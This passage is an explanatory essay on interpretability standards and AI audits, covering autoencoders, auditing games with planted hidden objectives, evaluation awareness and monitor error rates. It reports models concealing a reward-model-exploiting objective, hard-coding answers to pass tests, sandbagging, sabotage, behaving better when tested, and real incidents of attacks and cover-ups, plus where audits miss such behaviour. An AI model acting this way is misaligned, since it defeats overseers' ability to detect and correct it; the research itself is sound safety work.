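Even perfect descriptions of single neurons could omit a feature that exists only in a combination. Suppose that a feature raises the activation of each of 1,000 neurons by 0.16, while other influences, independent from one neuron to the next, make each activation vary with a standard deviation of 1. Nobody would notice the feature in any one neuron. A later layer that added up the 1,000 activations would see

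$$\frac{1000\times0.16}{\sqrt{1000}}\approx 5$$

standard deviations of change, which is easy to detect.

The ablation result is evidence against models relying heavily on such signals, because setting the weakest activations to zero should destroy most of them. But the 2.9% is an average over tokens, so a feature could still matter a great deal on a few tokens. Cammarata has said it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*.

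Factual knowledge shows a milder version of the problem. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. Those neurons mostly represented related concepts, so the fact is distributed but still readable. This helps someone who starts with a fact and wants to see how the model retrieves it. Going from the neurons to a list of facts is harder. A reader can't tell from separate entries for Gospels, authors and John whether the model stores the fact that John wrote the fourth Gospel. Qwen3-32B also has about 1.3 trillion pairs of neurons, so it is infeasible to check even the pairs one by one.

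In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers report similarly mixed results for detecting harmful text. Selected neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The classifiers may use information spread over more neurons, or harmfulness may be a human category that the model doesn't represent as one thing.

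Features can also lie outside the neurons, such as in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. It has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If that is right, Cammarata could be correct that neurons are clean, and researchers would still need another method to find features in the residual stream. A neuron survey also doesn't cover what the attention layers compute.

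One could avoid these problems by defining a feature as whatever a single neuron does. Describing every neuron would then find every feature by definition, but those features would no longer include facts or signals spread over several neurons. Cammarata's essay recommends studying the network's own parts instead of trying to extract a complete list of features, so it doesn't need that definition.

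## Audits of models with hidden behaviours

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden objective or habit, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. This avoids the hindsight problem in case reports, and the first team can easily check whether the audit succeeded because it knows the answer. Repeating the game gives a hit rate, the share of attempts that find the planted behaviour. The reference set consists of behaviours, although auditors may use features to find them.

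### A model that exploits its graders

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku the hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models, which rate a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study that had supposedly found 52 biases common to all reward models. These ranged from harmless biases, such as rewarding chocolate in recipes, to harmful ones, such as penalising advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why.

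Four human teams investigated the model. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and prompted the model to speak in roles other than the assistant's. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1.2% of samples revealed something about the biases when the model wrote the user's side of a conversation, and 11.4% did when it described the assistant in the third person.

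With three wins and several methods in use, it is hard to say how much the autoencoder contributed. AI agents can play the same game many times, which makes it possible to compare methods. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that one such agent won 13% of the time, and that interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to winning. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that those agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the planted documents and failed with one trained without them. The autoencoder may have worked partly as a search engine for incriminating text. Finding a behaviour this way still counts as a discovery, but the method would be less useful when no document describes the problem.

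The replication, which used Llama 3.3 70B, is a little more encouraging. A public autoencoder not trained on the planted documents had a latent that was active both on those documents and where the model exploited a bias. In the original Llama model, however, the same latent was active mostly on chemistry and technology. The researchers already knew the objective when they found the latent, and they are unsure whether it would have helped a team that didn't.

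### Success rates by tool

A game with one planted objective can't show whether a tool works on other objectives. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 56 models trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, secretly favouring Russia's interests, and inventing citations about AI safety. Each behaviour appears in four models, which differ in whether the team planted it with example conversations or with documents describing it, and in how the team then trained the model not to confess.

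The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and the team gave it one extra tool at a time, with 16 attempts per model. Some of the results were:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
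| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Without the helper model, the three best tools did no better than chat. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they helped a lot on a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation. The agent succeeded on that model in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder, whose latents for AI governance led it to ask about policy. With each of three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15 attempts.

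An agent that finds a relevant latent doesn't always discover the hidden behaviour. One model wrote code that passed impossible tests by hard-coding the expected answers. Using the autoencoder, the agents found latents for the format of competitive programming problems, but they then asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. After finding an unexpected feature, an agent still has to work out what it means for the model's behaviour, and these agents often failed to do so.

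The agent could also make ten guesses per attempt and succeeded if any was right. The 58% rate therefore measures recall under generous rules and is little evidence of precision. Some of the other guesses may have been correct too, because the team didn't remove the habits that Llama already had.

False alarms can be common. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an auditor read 50 answers from a Llama model with no planted quirk. When the prompt forbade the model to deny having goals, the auditor reached the correct conclusion, that there was no quirk, in only 8% of trials. With two other prompts, it did so about half the time. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues included harmless decoys in a game about models that hide their abilities. At first, the human auditors flagged all three decoys and classified one of five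 models correctly. Once they could also train the models, they classified two of five correctly.

The hit rate also depends on how the researchers plant the behaviour. Averaged over tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest group of AuditBench models and 22.2% for the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found a related effect in 19 models with planted quirks. The logit lens, which translates an activation into likely next words, revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A search may therefore fail partly because the training damaged the model. Narrow training can also have the opposite effect, by leaving traces in the activations that make a planted behaviour unusually easy to find.

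### Turning activations into text

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describe an activation in sentences. They have two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes an explanation, *z*, of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only that text and tries to produce the original activation, *h*. Training reduces the average error

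$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2,\qquad z\sim \mathrm{AV}(h)$$

where AV is the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning: it writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes those that led to better reconstructions more likely.

This objective does not require the text to be true or even readable. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from unmodified copies, the verbaliser wrote nonsense. They therefore first trained both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text, and used a penalty to keep the verbaliser from drifting too far. After training on the summaries, the two parts together explained about 30% to 40% of the variance. By the end of training they explained 60% to 80%, so the explanations are clearly incomplete by the reconstruction standard.

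The explanations can reveal things nobody was looking for, because the researcher doesn't have to ask a question. During training, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the explanations mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka, which was the only plausible cue for Russian. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

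### Signs that a model suspects a test

Anthropic also used the method in its audit of Opus 4.6 before release, to look for unverbalised evaluation awareness, in which a model internally represents that it is being tested but doesn't say so. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

One test gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined and never mentioned a test, but an explanation included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took explanations at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response if any of them referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16% in a test of destructive coding and 26%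 on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% in ordinary conversations on claude.ai. The rate exceeded 5% on ten of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced any suspicion.

Nobody can observe the model's belief directly, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when the belief should:

- It was higher on evaluations than on ordinary use. Among 50 coding sessions from inside Anthropic, only two counted, and both were about designing evaluations.
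- On six evaluations, steering the activations towards a direction for being tested raised it, and steering away lowered it.
- When Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, it fell or stayed the same on all of them, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

The steering result shows that the verbaliser can read such a direction when researchers add it, which is weaker than showing that the model uses the direction unprompted. The comparison with ordinary use is weak for a different reason. Some explanations only describe a task as looking like SWE-bench, and recognising a format isn't quite the same as suspecting a test. Together, the checks support the claim that the method finds some unspoken awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat the percentages as measures of how strong or frequent the belief is.

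The measure can also miss awareness that the model states openly. On the blackmail test, the measure was lower than the rate at which Opus 4.6 said it suspected a test, partly because only some tokens are sampled. If a response has 3,000 tokens and the suspicion is readable at only 20 of them, a random sample of 50 tokens will miss all 20 about 72% of the time. But even explanations of tokens next to the stated suspicion often didn't mention it.

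### The same game with the new tool

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then gave the method to an agent auditing the Marks model. Without access to the training data, agents with a natural language autoencoder identified the hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. Sparse autoencoders, trained on the same general text, did not reliably help. They had latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea linking them.

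This is good evidence of discovery, because the new tool had not been trained on the planted documents. But it started from a copy of the audited model, as it would in a real audit, so it could use what the model had learned from those documents. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which they thought earlier rules had undervalued.

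The choice of layer helped the auditors somewhat. The researchers trained the tool just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Versions trained two-thirds of the way through the model often named individual biases but never the concept of reward-model bias. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to pick. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduce this problem in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* by giving the verbaliser activations from 28 layers at once. On a small open model, this made the verbaliser more sensitive to concepts that were easier to read in early layers.

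### False statements in the explanations

The most serious reported failure is that explanations contain false claims, and they may even quote phrases that aren't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of such errors, which stayed roughly flat throughout training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true. Researchers can check a quotation against the text, but they can't check a claim about the model's reasoning this way, so Anthropic looks for independent evidence before relying on such a claim.

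Good reconstruction isn't enough to prevent this. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an earlier system whose explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes classified the same activations better. An explanation can identify an activation without describing it well, as a serial number identifies a car. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), pairs trained on artificial data developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so codes of that kind probably aren't a large problem in their system.

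Bazzani and Mossing cut the number of false claims by rewarding true statements during a short final phase of training. When they did this throughout training, the explanations became vague. They also found that with longer training, the explanations first got better and then got worse at showing when a book was written or how the model had solved a maths problem, even though reconstruction kept improving.

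Recall is incomplete even for a simple planted secret. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it, and the explanations stated the word at 14% to 27% of positions. If the secret is present throughout, 20 independent readings at 14% per position would reveal it about 95% of the time. The explanations are more likely to miss a thought that appears at only one position.

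### What a hit rate measures

A hit rate estimates recall over behaviours like the planted ones. Suppose that auditors think there is a probability π that a model has a behaviour of this kind, and that their method has a hit rate *h*. If they search and find nothing, and the method never raises false alarms, the probability becomes

$$\Pr[\text{present}\mid\text{not found}]=\frac{\pi(1-h)}{\pi(1-h)+(1-\pi)}$$

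If the probability that a model has a hidden behaviour starts at 10%, a clean audit lowers it to about 4.5% with a hit rate of 58%, the rate for AuditBench's best tool. With a hit rate of 22%, the rate for AuditBench's hardest group of models, the probability falls only to about 8%. How much a clean audit lowers the probability therefore depends a good deal on which models resemble the one under audit, and that is uncertain.

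The number of behaviours limits the estimate more than the number of attempts does. AuditBench made thousands of attempts, but they covered only 14 behaviours. Even a tool that found all 14 every time could still miss up to 19% of similar behaviours, by the same calculation as for a perfect score on a list of concepts. Researchers also chose the 14 behaviours rather than sampling them at random.

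For other kinds of behaviour, *h* is unknown and could be close to zero. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues warn that a behaviour planted by narrow training may be easier to find than one that emerges more diffusely. Another agent in Anthropic's 2025 study found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. A commenter pointed out that the misses included hard-coding test cases and deliberately poor research, which are among the more dangerous behaviours on the list. Three misses are too few to show that the agent tends to miss dangerous behaviours, but an average hit rate would not reveal such a tendency.

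Little evidence comes from behaviours that nobody planted. Anthropic's CHIVE project collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary use and tested how edits to the prompt changed them. Agents with tools that read activations predicted the effects of these edits no better than agents that only read the transcript. This tested how well agents explain behaviours that have already been found, not how often they find them, but it is a reason to be careful about applying results from planted behaviours to unplanted ones.

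Finding one problem in an audit reveals little about whether there is a second. Each AuditBench model has one planted behaviour, and an attempt succeeds as soon as one guess matches it. In the Marks game, natural language autoencoders helped agents find the model's motivation but didn't significantly increase the number of individual biases they found.

### Enough to act on

Defenders of audits can reply that auditors don't need a complete list, because one serious finding is enough to justify delaying a release or repairing the training data. For example, in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work without hiding it, and mixed them with two benign ones. A human auditor with an automated agent classified all five correctly within two hours. The auditor put the chance of sabotage above 97%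 for the three saboteurs and would have tried hard to block them. The auditor had missed some incriminating evidence, but finding it wouldn't have changed the decision.

This seems right when an audit finds something, but when it finds nothing, the decision to release the model depends on what the audit could have missed, which the discovery standard doesn't help assess. How much a safety case can rely on a clean audit is a separate question.

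Using several tools can lower the chance of a miss. If two tools miss a behaviour with probabilities $m_1$ and $m_2$, then

$$\Pr[\text{both miss}]=m_1m_2+c$$

where *c* is the covariance between their misses. Suppose each tool misses half of all behaviours. If the misses are independent, *c* is zero and the pair misses 25%. If both tools miss the same half, *c* is 0.25 and the second tool adds nothing.

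Some tools complement each other. In AuditBench, 17 of 64 attempts with chat alone identified a model's habit of deferring to users, compared with 41 with Petri's summaries. Chat alone did better on a hidden concern with animal welfare, with 60 successes to Petri's 37. In Treutlein and colleagues' game, the automated agent alone found one of the three saboteurs. By averaging across transcripts, its summaries had hidden clear evidence against the other two, which the human found by reading transcripts individually.

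Other tools fail on the same models. None of AuditBench's five tools that use activations helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), five prompting techniques all had a detection rate of 0% until the auditors learned whom the model was loyal to, and the rate rose only modestly after that. Using five tools adds little to using one if they all depend on the auditor asking about the right subject.

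Repeated runs of one agent have the same weakness. Anthropic's 2025 agent tended to fixate on its early ideas. Pooling the findings of many runs raised its success rate from 13% to 42%, but just four fully independent runs would have had about a 43% chance of at least one success. The comparison is rough, because the pooled system also had to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones, but it suggests that additional runs of the same agent help much less than independent runs would.

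## Which standard a method should meet

Researchers can agree about what sparse autoencoders, neuron descriptions and audits have found and still disagree about whether those methods have succeeded, because they want different things from interpretability. Proving that a model is safe requires a method that misses nothing relevant, while a researcher who wants to know why a model misbehaved on one occasion may need only one good lead.

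### Ruling out a deceptive mechanism

The best-known reason for wanting a full list of features is that it would let people make claims about everything a model could do. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that going through all of a model's features might one day give people confidence that it will never deliberately deceive them. Chris Olah made a similar case in the 2023 essay *Interpretability Dreams*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

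1. Whatever a model does, it does by means of its features.
2. Researchers have a list of all the model's features.
3. They can tell from the features, and the connections between them, which ones could form a mechanism for deception.
4. Nothing on the list could.
5. Therefore, the model has no mechanism for deception.

The need for a complete list comes from logic and has little to do with neural networks. Let *D*(*m*) mean that mechanism *m* is deceptive. A single example proves that the model has a deceptive mechanism. The opposite claim is about every mechanism in the model:

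$$\neg\exists m\,D(m)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\forall m\,\neg D(m)$$

If a model has a million and one mechanisms and auditors find no deception in a million of them, the last one could still be deceptive. Their findings are evidence against deception, but how strong that evidence is depends on whether a deceptive mechanism would be as easy to find as the others. It would probably be harder to find if training had rewarded the model for hiding it.

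The argument is valid, but its third premise is a strong assumption. To lie, a model has to represent what is true, what the listener believes and what it wants the listener to believe. An honest tutor correcting a pupil's mistake also represents all three. Deception might therefore lie in how a model combines individually harmless features, and a list of those features might not reveal it. Elhage and colleagues accordingly treat the list as a step towards ruling out certain kinds of circuit. A billion features form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, and a mechanism may involve many more than two features.

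In principle, researchers could satisfy the second premise without finding every feature. They could replace the model's activations with a dictionary's reconstructions, so that nothing outside the dictionary could affect the output. The model would lose a lot of capability, as GPT-4 did with reconstructions at just one layer. Researchers would also still have to know what each latent does in every context, and a latent with a good label can respond to something quite different on rare inputs.

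### Whether there is a list to complete

The argument also assumes that a model has a definite set of features. This could be false because the features don't divide into separate items, or because some of what the model does involves no features.

A model that recognises writing about tennis might have one feature for the sport, one for each tournament, or both. A larger dictionary will usually offer finer divisions, and it's hard to say at what point these come from the dictionary rather than the model. Some features may also have no meaning that a person could read from the text, such as an intermediate value that the model computes and uses immediately.

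A more serious difficulty is that some of a model's knowledge may not be represented by any feature. English speakers say "big red car", not "red big car", but usually can't state a rule for ordering adjectives. A language model might get the order right through many small tendencies in its weights, with no part that represents the rule. If a tendency to deceive took this form, a list of everything the model represents would omit it, however finely the features were divided.

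Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that "feature" was hard to define and considered three working definitions. They mostly thought of a feature as a property of the input that a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, though they weren't very attached to this definition. Under it, whether a small model has a given feature depends partly on what a larger network would do, so nobody could list all of the small model's features by examining that model alone.

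A set can have vague boundaries and still be useful. Nobody can say exactly how many mountains Switzerland has, because it's unclear when a ridge with two summits counts as two. But a list of Swiss mountains without the Matterhorn is certainly incomplete. Similarly, researchers can show that a dictionary lacks something important without knowing how many features there are. The vagueness is mainly a problem for claims that a dictionary is complete.

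The safety argument doesn't require a unique list either. Two dictionaries might divide the same activations differently, and either one would be enough if everything the model computes passed through its latents and people understood them all. This resolves the worry about tennis but not the one about adjectives. No choice of latents would express a tendency that the activations never represent, so a proof that a tendency is absent would have to cover the weights too.

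The objection weakens discovery claims much less. Suppressing the "rabbit" latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku changed the end of the couplet, and this would still be true if "rabbit" turned out to be several finer features. The objection still affects how people count and describe what they find. A claim to have found 50 new features has no definite meaning if people can't agree when one feature is really two, though a claim that the model picks its rhyme in advance avoids this problem. Descriptions may also be too narrow. Someone who had studied the last-digit latent only in sums would have called it an arithmetic feature and wouldn't have expected it in journal citations.

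### Judging methods by measurable tasks

Another response is that completeness may be a sensible idea but is a poor research goal. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, explains why the company's interpretability team stopped aiming to reverse-engineer whole networks. It gives three main reasons: near-complete understanding is still far off, incomplete understanding has already been useful, and researchers easily fool themselves unless they test their work against something outside it.

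To support the first premise, the team lists several obstacles. Features can be in superposition across several layers. Models increasingly write long chains of reasoning, use tools and take many turns, so a single pass through the network explains less of what they do. When researchers remove a component, others may compensate, which makes the experiment hard to interpret. The reconstruction error of learned dictionaries also shows no sign of going away. The team accepts that more time and investment might overcome these problems, and describes ambitious reverse engineering as "one bet among several".

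The main example for the second premise is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well on them. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this difference while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple vector, despite the effort the field had put into them.

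This result was useful even though it came from very partial understanding. Provided that the intervention itself didn't cause the bad behaviour, the 8% rate showed that the model would misbehave in some circumstances, which a few cases are enough to prove. If the rate had stayed at 0%, that would not have shown that the model was aligned, because the vector only partly suppressed its awareness of being tested.

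The team supports the third premise with its own history. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and for some time it measured progress by how well they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. The scores improved, but nobody knew what score was good enough or what a slightly better one would let people do. The team says it learned far more from proxy tasks, which are measurable problems on today's models that stand in for the goal researchers care about. These tasks included the detection tests that led it to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

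A proxy task can test understanding. For example, researchers might try to find a goal that someone has hidden in a model, or predict which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. The team judges a proxy task by whether success at it would make them think they were closer to the goal. They warn that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now, could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

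Nanda (2025), the team's leader, applies this to safety in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Nanda thinks the field has focused too much on reverse-engineering models thoroughly enough to be sure they contain no deception. In this view, interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI, but it can be a useful addition to other safeguards. A safeguard can be worth having even if it misses a lot, as long as the others don't miss the same things.

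This seems a good way to choose between methods for most purposes. The team also wants to judge ambitious reverse engineering by how much it helps with tasks, instead of by its approximation error. That is fair when people promote a method as useful. But a task can show that a method missed something only if the task designer knows the answer or can find it, so a method could do well on every task and still miss features that none of them involved. Good results on tasks would therefore not be enough to certify that a model has no hidden goal.

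A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that the most important scientific advances rarely begin with a plan for their use, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. The team behind the paper does leave some room for curiosity. It recommends exploring freely for a fixed period, about two weeks in its own case, and then looking for a task that would show whether the findings hold up.

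### The case for aiming higher

Days later, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Leo Gao, 2025) defended the goal of fully understanding neural networks. Gao, who works at OpenAI but was giving a personal view, offers two main reasons. First, different explanations can predict the same outward behaviour, especially if a model may be scheming, and knowing the mechanism could distinguish between them. Second, future models will differ from current ones, and people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

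Gao thinks researchers can measure progress towards full understanding even though nobody has defined it perfectly. They can test descriptions of features by replacing the real activations with those the descriptions predict and checking whether the model still performs well. They can test a circuit by removing everything else. Every existing method currently scores zero on the most demanding versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker versions and try to make them stricter over time.

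Gao's team has made progress with small models that it trains to be easier to interpret. The circuit for completing names in GPT-2 contained 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels. In the new models, the team explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Its test was also a little stricter, because it replaced everything outside the circuit with averages from the whole training text, while the GPT-2 study used averages from similar sentences. But neurons picked at random from these models are generally much harder to understand than those in the circuits. The team has therefore explained particular behaviours in models trained to be interpretable, but is still far from fully explaining even one small network.

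One commenter doubted that full understanding is attainable, because answering even one question about a model perfectly would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer. If the aim is only to give more reliable answers, the commenter saw little reason to call that aim ambitious rather than pragmatic.

This seems right about perfect answers, and it means that some narrow claims also need a kind of completeness. But Gao's reasons don't depend on perfection, since an account that correctly tells a scheming model from a confused one would be valuable even if it left much of the network unexplained. Another commenter gave a further reason to keep the ambitious goal. Training a model to remove a warning sign encourages it to hide the sign. Better understanding might let developers fix the cause instead, and might be harder for the model to evade.

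*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* responds to both sides, arguing that each gets something right and misses something. It credits the pragmatic side with seeing that research has to stay grounded in actual behaviour and data.

### Detecting most problems by 2027

In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a target between finding some problems and finding all of them. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he hoped for a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems in a model, such as deception, power-seeking and weaknesses that users could exploit. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei also bet that within 5 to 10 years it would be a dependable way to diagnose even very advanced AI.

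The reference set here consists of problems, and "most" allows for some misses. A scan could meet this target without listing every feature, just as a doctor can find a tumour without identifying every cell. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought this was only a small fraction, because even a small model might have a billion or more concepts. That would put the share at 3% or less. Amodei adds that even if researchers knew all the concepts and circuits, they would still have to work out how to use that knowledge to reduce risk.

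How much testing the target requires depends on what "reliably" and "most" mean. Suppose testers pick problems at random from those that real models have, and the scan finds five out of five. A scan that detected half of all problems would find all five only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵), so the result would be good evidence that the scan detects more than half. To show with 95% confidence that it detects more than 95% of problems, the scan would have to find 59 out of 59, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%.

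Nobody has a random sample of real models' problems, so auditors test on planted ones. The best tool in AuditBench found the planted behaviour in most attempts, but it prompted the model rather than reading its activations.

Amodei and Nanda disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A scan could detect most kinds of problem but miss most deceptive models, because a deceptive model may be unusually good at hiding what the scan looks for. Such a scan would meet Amodei's target, and Nanda would still be right that interpretability doesn't reliably find deceptive AI. They differ mainly over how far detection can improve, and neither needs to believe that a list of features will ever be complete.

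### Anthropic's change of priorities

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the traditional focus of Anthropic's interpretability team as a long-term effort to understand models fully, by splitting them into interpretable components and working out how these interact to produce behaviour. Over the past year, the team has focused more on work it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is also studying model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

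This is partly because the company now needs interpretability for everyday safety work: understanding misbehaviour, catching it during training and deployment, and predicting how training will affect a model's alignment.

Lindsey also worries that people will learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, monitors that read activations become more urgent.

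The third reason is the need to investigate incidents. Claude and other AI systems have attacked the computers of real people and organisations, and have tried to cover up unauthorised actions. To explain such an incident, investigators often need to know what the model was representing when it acted, or which parts of the context led it to act.

These reasons favour postponing full understanding but give little support for abandoning it, because they concern urgency. All of them could be true even if a complete account of a model were possible and valuable. Lindsey also writes of focusing "more" on near-term work, which describes a change in the balance of work. But if the urgent work never runs out, postponing a goal can have much the same effect as dropping it. Building a monitor for one kind of misconduct and explaining one incident will not automatically produce a list of everything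 in a model.

The change is compatible with Amodei's target, since detecting most problems is different from listing all features. But it means two of the largest interpretability teams now focus mostly on uses where a partial method can be good enough.

### Between one example and a complete list

Several standards require more than a single good example but less than a complete list. One is completeness for a single behaviour on a stated range of inputs. Gao tests for this by removing everything outside a circuit. A commenter on Gao's essay asked whether people could cover all the relevant inputs with small regions, each with its own explanation, even if no single explanation held everywhere. For some purposes that would be as good as a global explanation, but it is hard to know that the regions cover every relevant input, including those nobody has thought of.

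Another standard is a stated bound on the share of features that a method misses. Amodei's estimate is perhaps the closest to this for a commercial model, but it isn't a bound, because the billion is a guess and the 30 million are latents, which may not match the model's features one to one. A useful bound would also have to specify which features count, for example those active on at least one token in a million in a particular collection of text.

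Even a weak bound could help with detection. Suppose that a method lists a share *r* of all features, and that a harmful mechanism involves *k* of them. If each feature has the same chance of being on the list, independently of the others, then

$$\Pr[\text{the list includes at least one part}]=1-(1-r)^k$$

With *r* = 3%, a mechanism with 50 features would have about a 78% chance of having at least one of them on the list, while a mechanism with 5 features would have about a 14% chance. The true chances could be much lower, because dictionaries tend to miss rare features, and a rare mechanism may consist mostly of those. Someone would also have to recognise that a listed feature was part of the mechanism. Still, the list might give investigators a starting point, even if it is far too short to prove that a mechanism is absent.

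The third standard is that a method should do better than simpler tools. Google DeepMind recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning or training a probe, and designing something new only when those fail. This protects researchers from being impressed by a complicated method that adds nothing. But because the standard is relative, even the best available tool may miss most of what matters.

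The comparison also has to include the work of forming a hypothesis. The vector that worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came from one pair of prompts, but to write those prompts, researchers had to suspect that the model was recognising tests. When nobody has the right suspicion, researchers don't know which prompts to write and can't use the simple tool. Peng and colleagues base their defence of sparse autoencoders on such cases, and Nanda agrees that autoencoders are good for generating unexpected hypotheses.

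### The standard each use needs

A method for generating hypotheses needs to produce some good ideas that people can check and wouldn't have had otherwise. If it misses a feature, they lose an opportunity, but they don't have to assume that the list of features is complete.

Investigating an incident requires a nearly complete explanation of one action, though not of the rest of the model. Nanda imagines catching a model that has put a serious security vulnerability into important monitoring code. The model might have meant to sabotage the code or might have been confused, and other people are unlikely to respond properly without a rigorous case for what happened and why. A latent for sabotage that was active at the time would be a good lead, but investigators would also have to rule out the other explanations.

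A monitor needs known error rates. Suppose 100 conversations in a million involve misconduct, and a monitor catches 80% of those but also flags 1% of the innocent ones. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms for 80 real cases, so only about one flag in 126 would be right. If a simpler monitor caught 60% and wrongly flagged 0.1%, about one flag in 18 would be right, and a team with limited time to read flagged conversations might well prefer it. The team couldn't infer from either monitor's error rates how well it would detect kinds of misconduct that were missing from the test.

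Certifying that a model lacks a behaviour is the use that needs a complete list, one that covers every mechanism that could produce the behaviour. If certifiers can show only that the list misses a small share of these mechanisms, they can at most call the behaviour unlikely, and only if they have reason to think the missing mechanisms are no more dangerous than the rest.

| Use | Standard it needs | Cost of a miss |
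|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis generation | Some confirmed finds that simpler tools wouldn't have suggested | A lost opportunity |
| Incident investigation | Completeness for the behaviour in question, enough to rule out rival explanations | The wrong cause, and a repair that may not work |
| Monitoring | Known recall and false-alarm rates for stated kinds of misconduct, better than simpler monitors | Misconduct that nobody notices |
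| Certifying absence | Completeness over every mechanism that could produce the behaviour | A false assurance of safety |
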